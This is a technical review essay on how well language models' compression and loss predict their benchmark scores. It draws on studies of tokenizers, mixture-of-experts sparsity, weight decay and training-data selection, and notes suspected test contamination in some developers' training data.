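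The study covered knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematical reasoning. For each area, Huang and colleagues collected roughly 100 million characters of text: web pages from the public archive Common Crawl, Python code from GitHub, and mathematics papers from arXiv. The text dated from June to October 2023, so the models were unlikely to have trained on it. Every model could use at most 1,900 tokens of context. A longer context makes text easier to predict, which would have helped some models compress the text but not answer short benchmark questions. The models had between 1.3 billion and 72 billion parameters. Nineteen general-purpose models took all the tests, nine coding models took only the coding tests, and three mathematical models took only the mathematics tests.

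The correlation between the average score and the average bits per character was −0.93, where −1 would mean every model lay exactly on a downward-sloping line. Scores were typically 3.1 percentage points from the line. The correlations within the three areas were −0.94, −0.94 and −0.95, and those for most single benchmarks were close to these values.

| Benchmark | Task | Correlation | Typical error, in points |
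|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Choosing the ending of a passage | −0.88 | 1.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science questions | −0.91 | 2.3 |
| NaturalQuestions | Factual questions | −0.93 | 2.3 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions | −0.95 | 2.2 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | −0.89 | 2.1 |
| HumanEval | Short Python functions | −0.90 | 5.0 |
| MBPP | Basic Python problems | −0.92 | 5.5 |
| DS-1000 | Data-science code | −0.95 | 3.2 |
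| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | −0.92 | 6.8 |
| MATH | Competition problems | −0.90 | 3.3 |
| SAT-Math | College entrance questions | −0.93 | 4.4 |
| MMLU-Math | Mathematics questions from MMLU | −0.92 | 2.2 |

Huang and colleagues had not expected single benchmarks to fit a linear relation so well, since rewording a prompt can easily shift a score by two points. HellaSwag fitted worst, probably because the models' average accuracy had already passed 80%, which left little room for scores to differ.

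In the published scores, a reduction of 0.01 bits per character goes with a gain of about 1.4 points in knowledge and common sense, and about 2.5 points in both coding and mathematics. These gains are smaller than the typical errors, which are 1.9 points for knowledge and common sense, 4.0 for coding and 3.1 for mathematics. A difference of 0.01 bits per character is therefore a poor guide to which of two models will score higher, but a difference of 0.05 is usually enough to tell.

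### Models that scored above the line

The mathematics figures leave out three models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Huang and colleagues checked whether the benchmark questions were in any model's training data. Their method uses the 20% of tokens in a question to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities. If even those probabilities are high, the question was probably in the training data. The Qwen models had unusually high probabilities on GSM8K and MATH, and Huang and colleagues concluded that these models might have trained on practice questions from both benchmarks and on test questions from MATH. All three scored higher than their compression predicted, by 9 to 15 points on the published figures. Including them weakens the correlation in mathematics from −0.95 to −0.89. The exclusion seems reasonable because it rests on evidence other than the scores.

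Three coding models from the DeepSeek-Coder family also scored above the line, by roughly 4 to 8 points. Huang and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek had trained them on private data resembling HumanEval and MBPP, but they had no reliable way to check and kept the models in. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B compressed Python to 0.262 bits per character and averaged 46.6% on the coding benchmarks, while CodeLlama 7B compressed it to 0.268 bits and averaged only 32.7%. If the suspicions about both families are right, developers raised some scores beyond what compression would predict by choosing training text close to the tests.

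The correlation also depends on the format of the test. MMLU normally shows four lettered options and asks for a letter. Huang and colleagues instead showed the models only the question and compared the probabilities of the four answers, to avoid rewarding models that had practised on multiple-choice tests. Yi-6B and Falcon-7B compressed web text almost equally well, at 0.638 and 0.649 bits per character, and scored 45.8% and 41.9% in this format. With lettered options, Yi-6B rose to 64.0%, while Falcon-7B fell to 27.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Across the 19 general-purpose models, the correlation with compression weakens from −0.89 to about −0.66 in the lettered format. Huang and colleagues read the large gains as a possible sign of overfitting, but they may also reflect skill at matching an answer to its letter, which ordinary web pages rarely require.

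### Matching the text to the skill

The relation depends on which text the models compress. When Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with compression of web pages, or knowledge scores with compression of code, the correlation was much weaker. The published tables allow a comparison on the same models each time:

| Scores | Models | Matching text | Other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 16 general-purpose models, without Qwen | −0.97 (papers) | −0.79 (web pages) |
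| Knowledge and common sense | 19 general-purpose models | −0.94 (web pages) | −0.83 (code) |

The figures suggest several related abilities, which usually improve together but not always by the same amount. The choice of text to compress matters more than it would if compression measured one general ability. But how well a model compresses code still helps predict its knowledge of trivia, which it would not if the two areas were unrelated.

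For example, Mistral AI's Mixtral-8x7B and the largest model in Meta's first Llama series compress web pages almost equally well. Someone who looked only at those results would expect the two models to be equally able.

| | Mixtral-8x7B | Llama-1 65B |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per character, web pages | 0.559 | 0.557 |
| Knowledge and common-sense score | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Bits per character, Python code | 0.274 | 0.308 |
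| Coding score | 39.1% | 26.8% |
| Bits per character, mathematics papers | 0.394 | 0.441 |
| Mathematics score | 48.9% | 34.9% |

Mixtral is clearly better at compressing code and mathematics, and it scores 12 points higher in code and 14 points higher in mathematics. The fitted lines predict leads of about 8 and 12 points, so compression measured on text from the same area reflects most of the difference in ability. The most likely reason for the uneven results is a difference in training text.

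Recent models also differ in which kinds of text they compress well. In a November 2026 copy of Uncheatable Eval's *LLM Compression Leaderboard (Base Model)*, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B compressed new mathematics papers to 6.10% of their size, ahead of Google's Gemma 4 31B at 6.31%. On English Wikipedia, Gemma was ahead, at 6.93% to Qwen's 7.58%. The leaderboard does not list benchmark scores, so it cannot show whether the models' abilities differ in the same way.

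Compression predicts benchmark scores even better when the compressed text more closely matches the benchmark's content. MMLU draws on exams and textbooks, and its correlation strengthened from −0.89 to −0.93 when Huang and colleagues measured compression on textbooks instead of web pages. Among the coding benchmarks, the fit was closest for DS-1000, which tests data-science code, and the GitHub sample contained a lot of such code. For word problems that models solved by writing a Python program, compression of a mixture of code and mathematics papers predicted scores better than compression of either alone.

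Huang and colleagues left open how to find the best text for a given benchmark automatically. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (2025) attempts this with 32 models and a large collection of web pages, code, papers and books. For each benchmark, the method searches for tokens that high-scoring models predict unusually well or badly, and typically keeps about 30 of them. Since a formula with 30 adjustable weights can fit almost any set of 32 scores, a close fit to those models is little evidence of how well the chosen tokens would predict the scores of new ones.

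A mismatch between the text used to measure perplexity and the task can matter even among versions of a single model. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) examines financial language models that engineers have shrunk to save memory, and compares their perplexity on Wikipedia text with how much worse they became at financial tasks. Perplexity correctly ranked the shrinking methods for classification tasks but not for questions that required calculation. One method, GPTQ, gave better perplexity than another, AWQ, but did worse on all the numerical tests. With Wanda, a method that deletes weights, numerical ability largely collapsed but classification suffered far less, a difference that a single perplexity figure can't show.

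### Attempts to repeat the result

Newer models fit the original line less well, at least in coding. Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, 2025) tested coding models such as Qwen2.5-Coder and OpenCoder on the three Python benchmarks from the 2024 study and found no clear correlation between scores and bits per character. They suspected that some developers had mixed practice questions into base training, and that other models failed because they didn't follow the expected format. On one benchmark, for instance, 136 of StarCoder2-3B's responses contained no usable code.

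Xuyang and colleagues therefore gave every model a short extra course of training on 4,995 worked examples, intended to teach the format without adding knowledge. They stopped training each model once about 99% of its responses contained usable code. They also broadened the tests to include SQL (a language for querying databases), program repair, code explanation and predicting what a program does. They measured compression in bits per character on new GitHub code in nine languages. The correlation between bits per character and the logarithm of the average score was −0.956. A straight line on this logarithmic scale means that each equal drop in bits per character multiplies the score by the same factor, rather than adding the same number of points. Xuyang and colleagues suggest that the 2024 study's results fell on a straight line because they covered only part of this curve.

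The evidence for a curve is weaker than the evidence for a relation. The study reports a typical error of 0.057 for the logarithmic fit and 0.115 for a straight line, but these can't be compared directly because the first is an error in the logarithm of the score and the second is an error in the score itself. The logarithmic fit also can't hold indefinitely, because it predicts that scores keep multiplying as compression improves, and a percentage can't exceed 100. The study changed the tests, the text and the models' training all at once, so it isn't clear which change restored the correlation. The fit was worse for single tasks and especially poor for SQL. On one multilingual benchmark, OpenCoder's 1.5-billion-parameter model beat the 8-billion-parameter version by a wide margin, solely because it did better in C and C++.

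Yuan, Shao and Li (2025), in *Information Capacity*, tested 56 open models, including Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1. They divided the bits a model saves on each token by the logarithm of the computation it uses, and added a correction for model size. Among models of similar size, MMLU scores tracked this measure much better when it was computed on English text than on code or Chinese, as the earlier mismatches would suggest. But the measure's correlation with average token length is above 0.98, so it mostly reflects the tokenizer, which is a serious weakness in a test of compression.

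In one of their examples, Google's Gemma 3 has a very low value on code. Its 12-billion-parameter model scores only 25.7 on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, compared with 61.6 for Ministral 3 8B. On Uncheatable Eval, both models compress new Python code to 5.41% of its size, so the gap doesn't seem to come from a failure to compress code. The LiveCodeBench scores come from the developers' own reports and probably depend heavily on post-training, which would explain how models with equal compression could score so differently.

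Yuan and colleagues also found that post-training consistently made models worse at predicting, and therefore compressing, ordinary text, with the newest methods causing the largest declines. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, for example, fell from 0.176 to 0.160 on their compression measure. Developers nevertheless use post-training because it makes models more useful. ByteDance also released two versions of the base model, one with synthetic instructions in its training text and one without. Adding the instructions improved some benchmark scores and left compression practically unchanged, at 0.17628 compared with 0.17633. Scores can therefore rise while compression stays the same or gets worse, even if the two usually improve together across base models.

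### Training compute as a common cause

Spending more computation on a base model, by making it larger or training it on more text, tends to improve both its compression and its benchmark scores, which alone would produce a correlation between them. In the first Llama series, whose four models had the same developer and similar designs, compression of web pages improved from 0.629 bits per character in the smallest model to 0.557 in the largest, and scores on knowledge and common sense rose from 49.4% to 61.0%. Size also predicts compression fairly well. Uncheatable Eval fits a curve to 19 models with 135 million to 31 billion parameters, and none deviates from it by more than about 5%.

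In one sense, everything a base model learns must come from compression, because training rewards nothing else. But a larger network might save most of its bits by memorizing more names and phrases, and learn arithmetic separately because it has the capacity for both. Its overall compression would then predict its arithmetic ability while contributing little to it, much as in the networks that learned each cloned vocabulary separately.

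To find out whether better compression brings higher scores by itself, one would compare models with equal training compute. Huang and colleagues instead chose models that differed as much as possible in size, developer, training text and design. The variety shows that the relation isn't peculiar to one family of models, but it also makes the correlation larger. If a straight line accounts for a spread of *S* points among the scores, and the models typically miss the line by *E* points, the size of the correlation is

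*S* / √(*S*² + *E*²)

For knowledge and common sense, *S* is about 5.0 and *E* about 1.9, which gives a correlation of magnitude 0.93. The six largest models compress web pages almost equally well, so the same line accounts for a spread of only 1.9 points among them. If the typical error stays at 1.9, the expected magnitude falls to 0.7, even though the slope of the line is unchanged. The actual correlation is −0.31, but with so few models, the remaining gap could easily be chance. Among the seven smallest general-purpose models, which differ more in their scores, the correlation is still −0.81.

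Schaeffer and Koyejo give a more extreme example. An earlier study trained networks of several sizes with different vocabularies and reported a correlation of 0.989 between bits per character and another measure of prediction, which adjusts for how common each token is. Larger networks did better on both measures. When Schaeffer and Koyejo subtracted the average for each size, the correlation fell to 0.057, so the two measures were almost uncorrelated among networks of the same size with different vocabularies.

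Controlling for model size is not always appropriate. Developers improve compression largely by making models bigger and training them longer, so removing the effect of size also removes most of the improvement whose effects are being studied. A better approach is to change compression in some other way and see whether benchmark scores change too.

### The same documents through 85 tokenizers

Changing the tokenizer is one such way. Schaeffer and Koyejo used networks that Clara Meister had trained with 85 tokenizers. All had 24 layers and were trained on the same documents in the same order. Larger vocabularies need larger tables, so the networks ranged from 0.98 to 1.60 billion parameters, but they otherwise differed only as much as the tokenizers required.

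Schaeffer and Koyejo measured each model's bits per byte on the questions and reference answers from GSM8K, the coding benchmarks MBPP and HumanEval, and BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one. The correlations between bits per byte and benchmark scores were weak or close to zero.

| Benchmark | Correlation, benchmark's own text | Largest size that noise allows | Rank correlation, separate general text |
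|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | +0.02 | 0.90 | +0.11 |
| MBPP | −0.22 | 0.51 | −0.16 |
| HumanEval | −0.28 | 0.77 | −0.26 |
| GSM8K | −0.30 | 0.66 | −0.65 |

Even on GSM8K, differences in bits per byte on the benchmark's text accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in scores. The correlations are weak partly because of noise, since training the same network twice can give noticeably different scores. Schaeffer and Koyejo estimated how strong each correlation could be given that noise, and all four observed correlations were less than half that strong. BLiMP has the least noisy scores of the four benchmarks but the weakest correlation.

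Tomasz Limisiewicz, another researcher, objected that compression should be measured on new text that resembles the training data, not on the benchmark. The right-hand column shows the results of measuring it this way, excluding one outlying tokenizer. The relation becomes about as strong as it could be given the noise for GSM8K, but stays weak for the other three benchmarks. Schaeffer and Koyejo reject this kind of comparison because its result depends on the choice of text. On multilingual text, for example, networks that compressed *worse* tended to score higher on MBPP. But Huang and colleagues also compared benchmark scores with compression of separate text, so the right-hand column is the fairer test of their result.

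### Where the bits of an answer go

Schaeffer and Koyejo explain the weak correlations by dividing the bits of a correct answer into three parts. The *format* term is the cost of giving one of the available answers at all, as opposed to some other text. The *decision* term is the cost of choosing the correct one among them. The *rendering* term is the cost of expressing that choice in the exact words of the reference answer. The three costs add up to the total:

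total bits = −log₂ P(an available answer) − log₂ P(the correct one, given an available answer) − log₂ P(the exact words, given the correct one)

One of their sample questions asks which piece of safety equipment keeps mould spores out of the lungs. The options are safety goggles, a breathing mask, rubber gloves and a lead apron, and the reference answer is "breathing mask". Suppose that two models see only the question, and that when either model chooses the mask, it writes "a breathing mask" half the time. This probability and those below are invented.

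| | Model A: probability | Bits | Model B: probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format: gives one of the four answers | 1/16 | 4 | 1/4 | 2 |
| Decision: chooses the mask | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 | 2 |
| Rendering: writes exactly "breathing mask" | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Total | 1/64 | 6 | 1/32 | 5 |

Suppose that Model B gives the goggles a probability of 1/2 among the four answers. Model B then gets the question wrong and Model A gets it right, but Model B needs fewer bits for the correct answer. It saves two bits because it is more likely to name some piece of equipment from the list, and loses only one because it gives the wrong piece a higher probability. Accuracy depends only on which option has the highest probability, so the format and the rendering don't affect it.

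The number of bits in the decision term depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) shows that perplexity favours a more confident model only if its accuracy has risen enough to match. On yes-or-no questions, for example, a model that gives its chosen answer a probability of 60% and is right 70% of the time needs 0.91 bits per question. One that gives its choice 95% and is right 75% of the time needs 1.14 bits. The second model is more accurate but compresses the answers worse, because when it is wrong it has given the right answer a probability of only 5%.

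In multiple-choice tests with a single wording for each option, the rendering term is zero, and researchers can calculate the format and decision terms exactly. Schaeffer and Koyejo did this for 49 trained models on four benchmarks, scoring both the option letters and the full answers. In all sixteen comparisons between tokenizers, the format accounted for more of the difference in bits than the decision did. With full answers, a difference of one bit per byte corresponded to a difference of 0.03 to 0.46 bits in the decision term, with the lowest figure on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Among models trained on the same documents, the decision term ranked accuracy on ARC-Easy better than the total number of bits did, with correlations of −0.89 and −0.37 respectively. On MMLU, the decision term predicted accuracy no better than the total.

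The split also suggests why extra training on the answer format might have helped in the coding study. If all the models give their answers in the expected form, less of the difference between their scores comes from format. Rendering also matters for coding problems because many programs pass the same tests, and the reference solution is only one of them. A model that would choose different variable names can need many more bits to encode the reference solution without being any worse at programming.

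Schaeffer and Koyejo conjecture that intelligence is better understood as telling right continuations from wrong ones than as compression, and that the two coincide only in models that predict text almost perfectly. Their experiments don't test the second claim, because the 85-tokenizer networks were trained on only about ten billion tokens, a tiny amount by current standards, and were far from perfect prediction.

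These experiments do not refute the 2024 result. The networks were close in size and were trained on the same documents, so their compression and scores could not vary much, which weakens any correlation. Changing the tokenizer also affects the format term more than the decision, whereas more parameters and training text can help a network learn which answer is right. Across models as different as Falcon-7B and Mixtral, these improvements are large enough to outweigh the effects of tokenizers and wording. Between two models of similar size, a small advantage in bits per character may come entirely from parts of the text that have no bearing on whether an answer is correct.

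## Equal loss, unequal abilities

Mixtral-8x7B and the largest of the first Llama models compress web pages almost equally well but differ widely in mathematical ability. However, their training text and architectures also differ. A stricter test compares models that were trained on the same text and reach the same loss on it. If compression determines a model's abilities, these models should have the same strengths and weaknesses.

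Nothing in the definition of loss guarantees that they will. Loss is an average, so a model can make up for worse predictions in one kind of text with better ones in another. Suppose that three quarters of the characters in a collection come from encyclopedias and the rest from worked mathematics. Two invented models might need these numbers of bits per character:

| | Encyclopedias | Mathematics | Whole collection |
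|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Model B | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.75 |

Model B is clearly better at mathematics and slightly worse at facts, but the total loss shows neither difference. Researchers have reported evidence both for and against the idea that training produces such pairs in practice.

### One curve for each training text

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, looked for such differences in more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved at different points in training. They recorded each checkpoint's loss on general text and its loss on the correct answers to nine benchmarks, including HellaSwag, ARC and MMLU. For any one way of training, the points fell close to a single curve, which they call a shifted power law:

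L_test ≈ K × (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

L_text is the loss on general text and L_test is the loss on the benchmark answers. E_text and E_test are the lowest values these losses could reach with training on that text. K sets the slope of the curve and κ sets its bend. Suppose that E_text is 2, E_test is 3, K is 1.5 and κ is 1. A model with a loss of 3.0 on general text then has a test loss of 4.5. If its loss on general text falls to 2.6, its test loss falls to 3.9.

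To find out what moves the curve, Mayilvahanan and colleagues changed one part of the training at a time, trained new networks from scratch, and checked whether their checkpoints fell on the old curve. Networks of different depths and widths did, as did networks that processed 1,024, 2,048 or 3,076 tokens at a time and networks trained with different learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights). A different tokenizer moved the curve only a little once they measured loss per byte. Even replacing the transformer with Mamba, a design that keeps a running summary of the text instead of processing each new token against every earlier one, made little difference. Changing the training text moved the curve a lot, and even removing duplicate documents from one collection shifted it slightly.

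Their published figures for networks of about 420 million parameters show both effects. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of web pages selected for educational value, and C4 is a more general collection of web pages.

| Loss (lower is better) | Llama design, FineWeb-Edu | Mamba, FineWeb-Edu | Llama design, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over five general text collections | 3.58 | 3.63 | 3.58 |
| ARC-Easy | 5.73 | 5.27 | 6.25 |
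| ARC-Challenge | 5.26 | 5.06 | 5.63 |
| HellaSwag | 3.02 | 3.01 | 2.95 |
| MMLU | 2.24 | 2.14 | 5.33 |
| PIQA (everyday physical common sense) | 3.96 | 3.94 | 3.76 |

The two Llama networks have the same average loss on general text, but the one trained on educational pages does better on the exam questions, and the one trained on C4 does better on the two tests of common sense. The very large gap on MMLU probably reflects familiarity with the form of exam questions more than knowledge, since networks this small barely beat guessing on MMLU. Between the first two columns, which differ only in architecture, most of the gaps are small. The exception is ARC-Easy, where Mamba's loss on the answers was 0.46 lower even though the two networks had the same loss of 2.90 on FineWeb-Edu. Going from the 365-million-parameter Llama network to the 417-million one lowered the ARC-Easy loss by only 0.05.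 When trained on the other two texts, the two architectures were much closer on this test, so the gap may not mean much, but networks on "the same curve" can evidently still differ somewhat on single tests.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, turned this result into a working principle, which they call the perplexity-capability correspondence. It holds that models pretrained on the same text have equal capabilities if they have equal perplexity, even if nobody can predict those capabilities in advance. In their account, the training text determines a curve of capabilities, the loss determines a point on the curve, and a better network design only lets a model reach each point with fewer resources. The curve for a particular task can be irregular or even turn downwards.

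If this is right, researchers can compare designs by loss alone and run most of their experiments on tiny models. A single training run at 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million. Lourie and colleagues used the compute they saved to train hundreds of networks with different settings, comparing two positions for the normalization step, which rescales the numbers inside each layer. They checked the correspondence between loss and performance on several easy benchmarks, and both designs followed the same trend.

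The researchers' claim is more cautious than the principle. They write that models with the same loss have a similar "conditional distribution" of capabilities, which means that their scores scatter around the same average by a similar amount. Two individual models could still differ. The largest network in the study had 268 million parameters, and the researchers had to choose tasks on which networks of that size show some skill. That rules out multi-step mathematics problems, so the check covers only part of the ability profile.

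### Networks that use only some of their weights

Mayilvahanan and colleagues doubted that any other architecture would change their findings, since they had covered the main ones. But they did not include mixture-of-experts models, and many leading systems now use this design, including DeepSeek-V3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, every token passes through all the weights of every layer. A mixture-of-experts model replaces one part of each layer with many alternative versions called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. If the router sends each token to two of 64 experts, the layer stores 32 times as many expert weights as it uses on any one token. Developers therefore distinguish a model's total parameters, which limit how much it can store, from its active parameters, which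 determine how much computation it uses per token. Sparsity is the share of experts that a token doesn't use, about 97% in this example.

*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) gives theoretical reasons why experts should help with memory more than with reasoning. Suppose a network has to memorize arbitrary yes-or-no labels for *n* items. There are 2 to the power *n* ways to label them, and a network with W weights of *c* bits each can express at most 2 to the power *c*W functions, so it needs at least *n*/*c* weights. A dense network has to use all of those weights on every item, but a mixture of experts can divide the items among its experts. With a million items and 100 experts, each expert would have to memorize about 10,000 labels.

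Jelassi and colleagues use as their example of reasoning the task of deciding whether two points in a graph are connected through one intermediate point. They prove that a one-layer network below a certain width cannot do this, however many experts it has. The layer has to fit information about all the connections into a list of numbers whose length is the network's width, and the experts receive only that list. A mixture of experts is narrower than a dense network with the same total number of parameters. With 64 experts, it is only an eighth as wide, because the number of weights grows with the square of the width. The proof covers a single layer, and real models have dozens, so it is suggestive at best for them.

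Small experiments agreed with the theory. When networks had to memorize an invented phone book, their capacity depended on total parameters, and a mixture of experts with 42 million active parameters beat a dense network with ten times as many. Extra experts helped little in finding the shortest path through a graph of 50 points, where accuracy depended mostly on active parameters.

Jelassi and colleagues trained dense and mixture-of-experts language models on about 63 billion tokens and compared those with equal perplexity. The mixture-of-experts models answered more factual questions correctly, but the two kinds did about equally well in common sense and mathematics. The researchers conclude that a network can reach the same loss by memorizing more or by reasoning better, and that its architecture influences which it does.

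### When lower loss makes mathematics worse

In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) compared mixture-of-experts models that had from 8 to 256 experts per layer and used between 2 and 16 of them for each token. They trained every model on the same 125 billion tokens: 43 billion of web text, 32 billion of mathematics, 49 billion of scientific and reference text, and 1 billion of code.

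Adding experts while keeping the active computation constant lowered the loss on both the training text and new text. Scores on the factual benchmark TriviaQA and on HellaSwag rose as the loss fell, and for a given loss they hardly depended on sparsity. On the grade-school word problems of GSM8K, models with lower loss did better only up to a point. Past that point, the loss kept falling but the models got worse, both in accuracy and in the probability they gave to the correct solutions. Models with more active parameters reached a lower overall loss before this happened, and their best results were better. At equal loss, models that used more experts per token were better at mathematics.

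The researchers repeated the experiment with a training mixture dominated by Python code and found the same turn on the programming benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP. They also tried two standard ways to improve a finished model: reinforcement learning on GSM8K's training problems, and having each model write 128 answers to every problem and submit the most common one. Both raised scores, but the models with the lowest loss still fell behind. Nakamura and colleagues report that the developers of GLM-4.5, a Chinese model, had also found that models with identical training loss differed markedly in reasoning.

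Nakamura and colleagues' intuitive explanation is that reasoning needs both a lot of computation per token and a lot of training per parameter. Extra idle experts add no computation per token, and with a fixed amount of text, each additional expert leaves less training for the others. Accuracy on the mathematics problems peaked at about 20 training tokens per total parameter, or about 6 billion parameters for a model trained on 125 billion tokens. Memory kept improving well beyond that size.

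The result is also limited because developers of leading models train on far more text. Nakamura and colleagues accept that with more data, the best design even for reasoning might have more idle experts. Reasoning may therefore have worsened because the networks had too little text for their size. More active computation helped even among models with the same ratio of text to parameters, so that finding is more likely to hold in larger training runs.

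### Which ability departs from the loss

The two studies agree that equal loss doesn't imply equal abilities, but they disagree about which ability breaks the rule.

| Compared at equal loss | Jelassi and colleagues: dense against mixture-of-experts | Nakamura and colleagues: less sparse against more sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Mixture-of-experts better | About equal |
| Common sense | About equal | About equal |
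| Mathematics | About equal | Less sparse better |

Part of the conflict is only in the labels. Jelassi and colleagues count HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark, as reasoning, while Nakamura and colleagues count it as memorization. Both found that performance on common-sense tasks follows the loss, but they report this as a finding about different abilities.

The findings on facts and mathematics do conflict, and differences in the training text may explain much of the conflict. Jelassi and colleagues trained separate mathematics models on mathematical papers and worked problems, and matched them by perplexity on that material. Two models that predict worked problems equally well are likely to solve problems about equally well. Nakamura and colleagues matched models by their loss on a broad mixture in which only about a quarter of the text was mathematics. If a design change raises the loss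 on that quarter by 0.02 and lowers it by 0.02 on everything else, the total falls by about 0.01. A model can therefore get worse at mathematics while its overall loss improves, as with the two invented models at the start.

The studies also tested different ranges of designs. All the mixture-of-experts models in the 2024 study used two experts per token, so it could not compare using two with using sixteen. Based on the published dimensions, its largest models had roughly 3 or 4 billion parameters, or around 15 to 25 training tokens per parameter. Nakamura and colleagues saw mathematics performance peak at about that ratio, so the earlier study may have stopped just short of the decline. Conversely, if most of the gain in factual memory comes from replacing a dense network with any mixture of experts, a comparison among mixtures would miss it. Neither group tested these explanations.

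The studies' results are more similar than they look. At equal loss, the sparser model in each study was stronger on facts relative to mathematics, either because it did better on facts or because it did worse on mathematics. Jelassi and colleagues also found a sign of memorization within mathematics. They compared accuracy on problems from the training text, which the models had seen once, with accuracy on similar new problems. Above 159 million parameters, the gap in accuracy was larger for mixture-of-experts models than for dense ones.

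### How much depends on the tests

The evidence for and against the correspondence comes largely from different benchmarks. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used tests whose answers are a word, a phrase or the end of a short passage. Most of these tests cover common sense and school knowledge, and none requires a model to write out a chain of calculations. The studies agree where their tests overlap, since HellaSwag scores follow the loss in all the studies, including among Nakamura's very sparse models. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) adds support from mixture-of-experts models with up to 1 billion active parameters. The models' loss on benchmark answers loosely followed their loss on general text. But their accuracy was close to chance on every benchmark except HellaSwag, so they had few abilities that could have differed.

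The 2025 power law has the same weakness, since it describes the loss on the correct answer, not the number of correct answers. On ARC-Challenge, the Mamba networks followed the curve but never scored better than chance. A model can get better at predicting an answer's form without getting better at choosing the right answer, as the split of an answer's bits into format, decision and wording showed.

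The choice of tests cannot explain everything, however. TriviaQA also asks for short answers, and Jelassi and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models did better than expected from their perplexity on a group of tests that included it. In that case the architecture made the difference. In further runs, Nakamura and colleagues found that even with the number of experts fixed, changing the learning rate and starting weights opened a gap between memory and reasoning much like the one that sparsity produced. This conflicts with the finding that optimizer settings barely matter.

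There are exceptions among dense models too. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares a transformer with 64 wide layers and one with 256 layers of half the width, both trained on the same 250 billion tokens. Halving the width leaves each layer with a quarter as many weights, so by the usual count the two networks have the same number of weights in their layers. The wide network had a clearly lower training loss, but the deep one did slightly better on benchmarks. The study also found that a new design with the normalization step after each block beat the usual design on benchmarks despite a slightly higher training loss. Lourie and colleagues had decided where to put that step by comparing losses. Their networks were much smaller and their benchmarks easier, so a lower loss may go with better benchmark scores at that scale, but the design chosen that way may not be the better one for a large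 model.

### Loss before fine-tuning and results after it

Models with equal loss can also differ in ways that appear only with further training. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, trained base models with different amounts of weight decay, the penalty that keeps weights small. They then fine-tuned each model on twelve tasks, six of which required written-out reasoning. The table gives the weight decay that worked best by each measure; most developers use 0.1.

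| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Best for loss before fine-tuning | Best for reasoning after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The last row shows the clearest reversal. The model trained with the usual weight decay reached a loss of 2.6088. A weight decay of 0.3 gave a loss of 2.6208, and 1.0 gave 2.7064, almost 4% higher than the usual setting. Both models with higher loss did noticeably better than the first after fine-tuning.

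Mayilvahanan and colleagues found no effect of weight decay, but they tried only 0.1 and 0.033. Han and colleagues found that values below 0.1 made little difference to the loss, so the two results do not conflict. The two studies measured different things, however. Han and colleagues tested how well a model learns a task from new examples, which may not match how well it could do the task beforehand.

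Han and colleagues suggest several reasons for the effect. In models with stronger weight decay, simple linear probes could more easily detect whether a review was positive or what a news article was about. One set of attention matrices, which determine how much each token draws on the others, had about half the usual rank, so fewer numbers could describe them. The gap between loss on training text and on new text was also smaller. All three findings would fit the idea that these models had learned simpler structure. Simpler structure would shorten a two-part code, but ordinary loss does not measure it. This interpretation is speculative, and Han and colleagues did not measure description length.

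They also caution against overinterpreting the reversals. Lower loss usually went with better results after fine-tuning, each group contained at most ten models, and for very large models trained on far more text, lower loss might matter more than adaptability.

### Changing the mix

The choice of training text has the largest effect. In *DataMan*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to rate documents on 14 criteria, such as coherence, originality and accuracy. They used the ratings to select 30-billion-token subsets of a much larger collection, and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each. They measured each model's perplexity on the general collection and tested its in-context learning, which is the ability to answer questions from instructions and examples in the prompt without further training.

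| How they selected the text | Perplexity | Reading | Common sense | Knowledge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10.70 | 50.9 | 55.0 | 14.9 | 44.9 |
| By coherence | 10.72 | 54.9 | 58.8 | 16.1 | 48.3 |
| By educational value, loosely | 10.67 | 53.3 | 56.3 | 15.7 | 46.7 |
| By educational value, strictly | 13.54 | 54.7 | 54.9 | 14.4 | 46.7 |

The first three models have nearly the same perplexity, but their average scores differ by up to 3.4 points. The last two have the same average score, although the strict selection adds about a third of a bit per token to the loss. A model trained only on educational pages predicts other pages badly, but most of what it fails to predict is irrelevant to the tests. Peng and colleagues conclude that perplexity and in-context performance tend to move together, but not always. The correspondence between perplexity and capability applies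 only to models with the same training text, so these results don't contradict it. They show how much a developer can change scores at constant perplexity by choosing the text.

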